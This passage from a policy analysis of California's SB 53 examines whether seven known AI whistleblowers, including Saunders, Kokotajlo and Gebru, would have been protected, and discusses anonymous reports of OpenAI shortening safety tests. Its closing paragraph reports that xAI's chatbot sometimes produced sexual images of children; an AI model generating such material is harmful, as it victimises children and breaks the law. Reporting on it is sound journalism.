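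Wiener's staff confirmed that he had talks with TechNet before the vote and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Neither fact shows that TechNet or Anthropic asked for the role limit. Gandhi's account makes pressure from AI companies the most likely cause, but he was describing the companies' concerns in general. No public document appears to show who proposed the words "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing".

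### Would SB 53 have protected known insiders?

The Public Press argued that many well-known AI whistleblowers would have had no protection under SB 53, either because of their jobs or because they spoke before any harm occurred. The table tests that claim on seven people, assuming that SB 53 had been in force and that they worked in California for frontier developers. "Yes" means the person would probably have met the condition for a protected danger report.

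| Insider | Role | Subject | Recipient | Still employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, OpenAI safety researcher | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI researcher | Arguable | Probably | No | No |
| Helen Toner, OpenAI director | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Margaret Mitchell, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Timnit Gebru, Google AI ethics researcher | Doubtful | No | Partly | Yes |
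| David Evan Harris, Meta researcher | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | No |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft engineer | Doubtful | No | Partly | Yes |

William Saunders probably had a qualifying role on OpenAI's Superalignment team. But he resigned in February 2024, months before he signed the Right to Warn letter and testified to the Senate. The letter went to the public, which is not a protected recipient, and the Senate may not be one either. LawAI doubted that members of Congress count as a "federal authority", and Luskin also found the wording unclear. A general warning about a company's haste might also fall short of a "specific and substantial danger". If he had taken evidence of such a danger to the attorney general a month before he resigned, SB 53 would have protected him well.

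**Daniel Kokotajlo** is a similar case. He explained his departure on the forum LessWrong and refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, which put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. His role might have qualified for SB 53's protection, depending on his duties, but a claim based on what he published would have failed because of the audience he chose.

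Margaret Mitchell lost her job at Google after she protested the dismissal of her colleague Timnit Gebru. She was complaining about a colleague's treatment, not reporting a danger, so even a law that covered every Google employee would not have helped her unless she had reasonable grounds to think the dismissal was illegal. Gebru's dispute began when executives blocked a paper on the risks of large language models. The paper warned of problems such as environmental harm, which are very different from a single incident that kills more than 50 people.

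David Evan Harris, who had worked on Meta's civic integrity and responsible AI teams, is a poor example of someone the role limit leaves exposed. He had already left Meta when he appeared before the same Senate subcommittee as Saunders, and he mainly gave advice on regulation. He warned that technology lobbyists in California turned well-meant bills into "something that is meaningless" at the last minute. The warning looks prescient to SB 53's critics, but it disclosed neither a danger nor a violation by Meta.

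Shane Jones complained inside Microsoft, and then to regulators and the public, that the company's image generator produced violent and harmful pictures. He comes closest to the engineer critics have in mind, because he raised a safety problem in a product and wanted the company to fix it. But the pictures did not threaten mass casualties, so even a safety researcher at a frontier developer could not have made a danger report about them.

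In each of the seven cases, the subject, recipient or timing of the disclosure would have caused trouble whatever the employee's role, so removing the limit alone would not have protected any of them. This counts against the Public Press's explanation, but not against its conclusion that most of these people would have been exposed. The cases also don't show that the limit is harmless, because people become well-known whistleblowers by going public, which SB 53 doesn't protect anyone for doing. An engineer who quietly warns her manager or the attorney general and loses her job for it is much less likely to appear in a list of famous cases.

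The anonymous disclosures have the same bias. AIWI found that the press was the main outlet in most of the 16 cases, so SB 53 would not have protected the sources in those cases even if they had all worked on safety. Two of the cases show what would have changed if the same people had gone to the authorities.

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, at least one of whom had tested a model, told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. They also said that some tests used earlier versions of a model than the one the company released. Today any OpenAI employee could report the use of earlier versions to the attorney general if the company had implied in a transparency report that it tested the released one. The shorter schedule might not break any rule. If it didn't, only a covered employee could report it as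 a danger, and she would need evidence that it created a catastrophic risk.

xAI workers who labelled data described user requests for sexual images of children, and said the company's chatbot sometimes produced them. xAI filed no reports in 2024 with the national clearinghouse for such material. Federal law requires online providers to report the material when they know about it, so a worker who told the police or the attorney general could probably have relied on Section 1102.5, as long as she was legally an employee. Having safety duties would not have changed her protection, because the material was illegal and the danger was not catastrophic in SB 53's sense.
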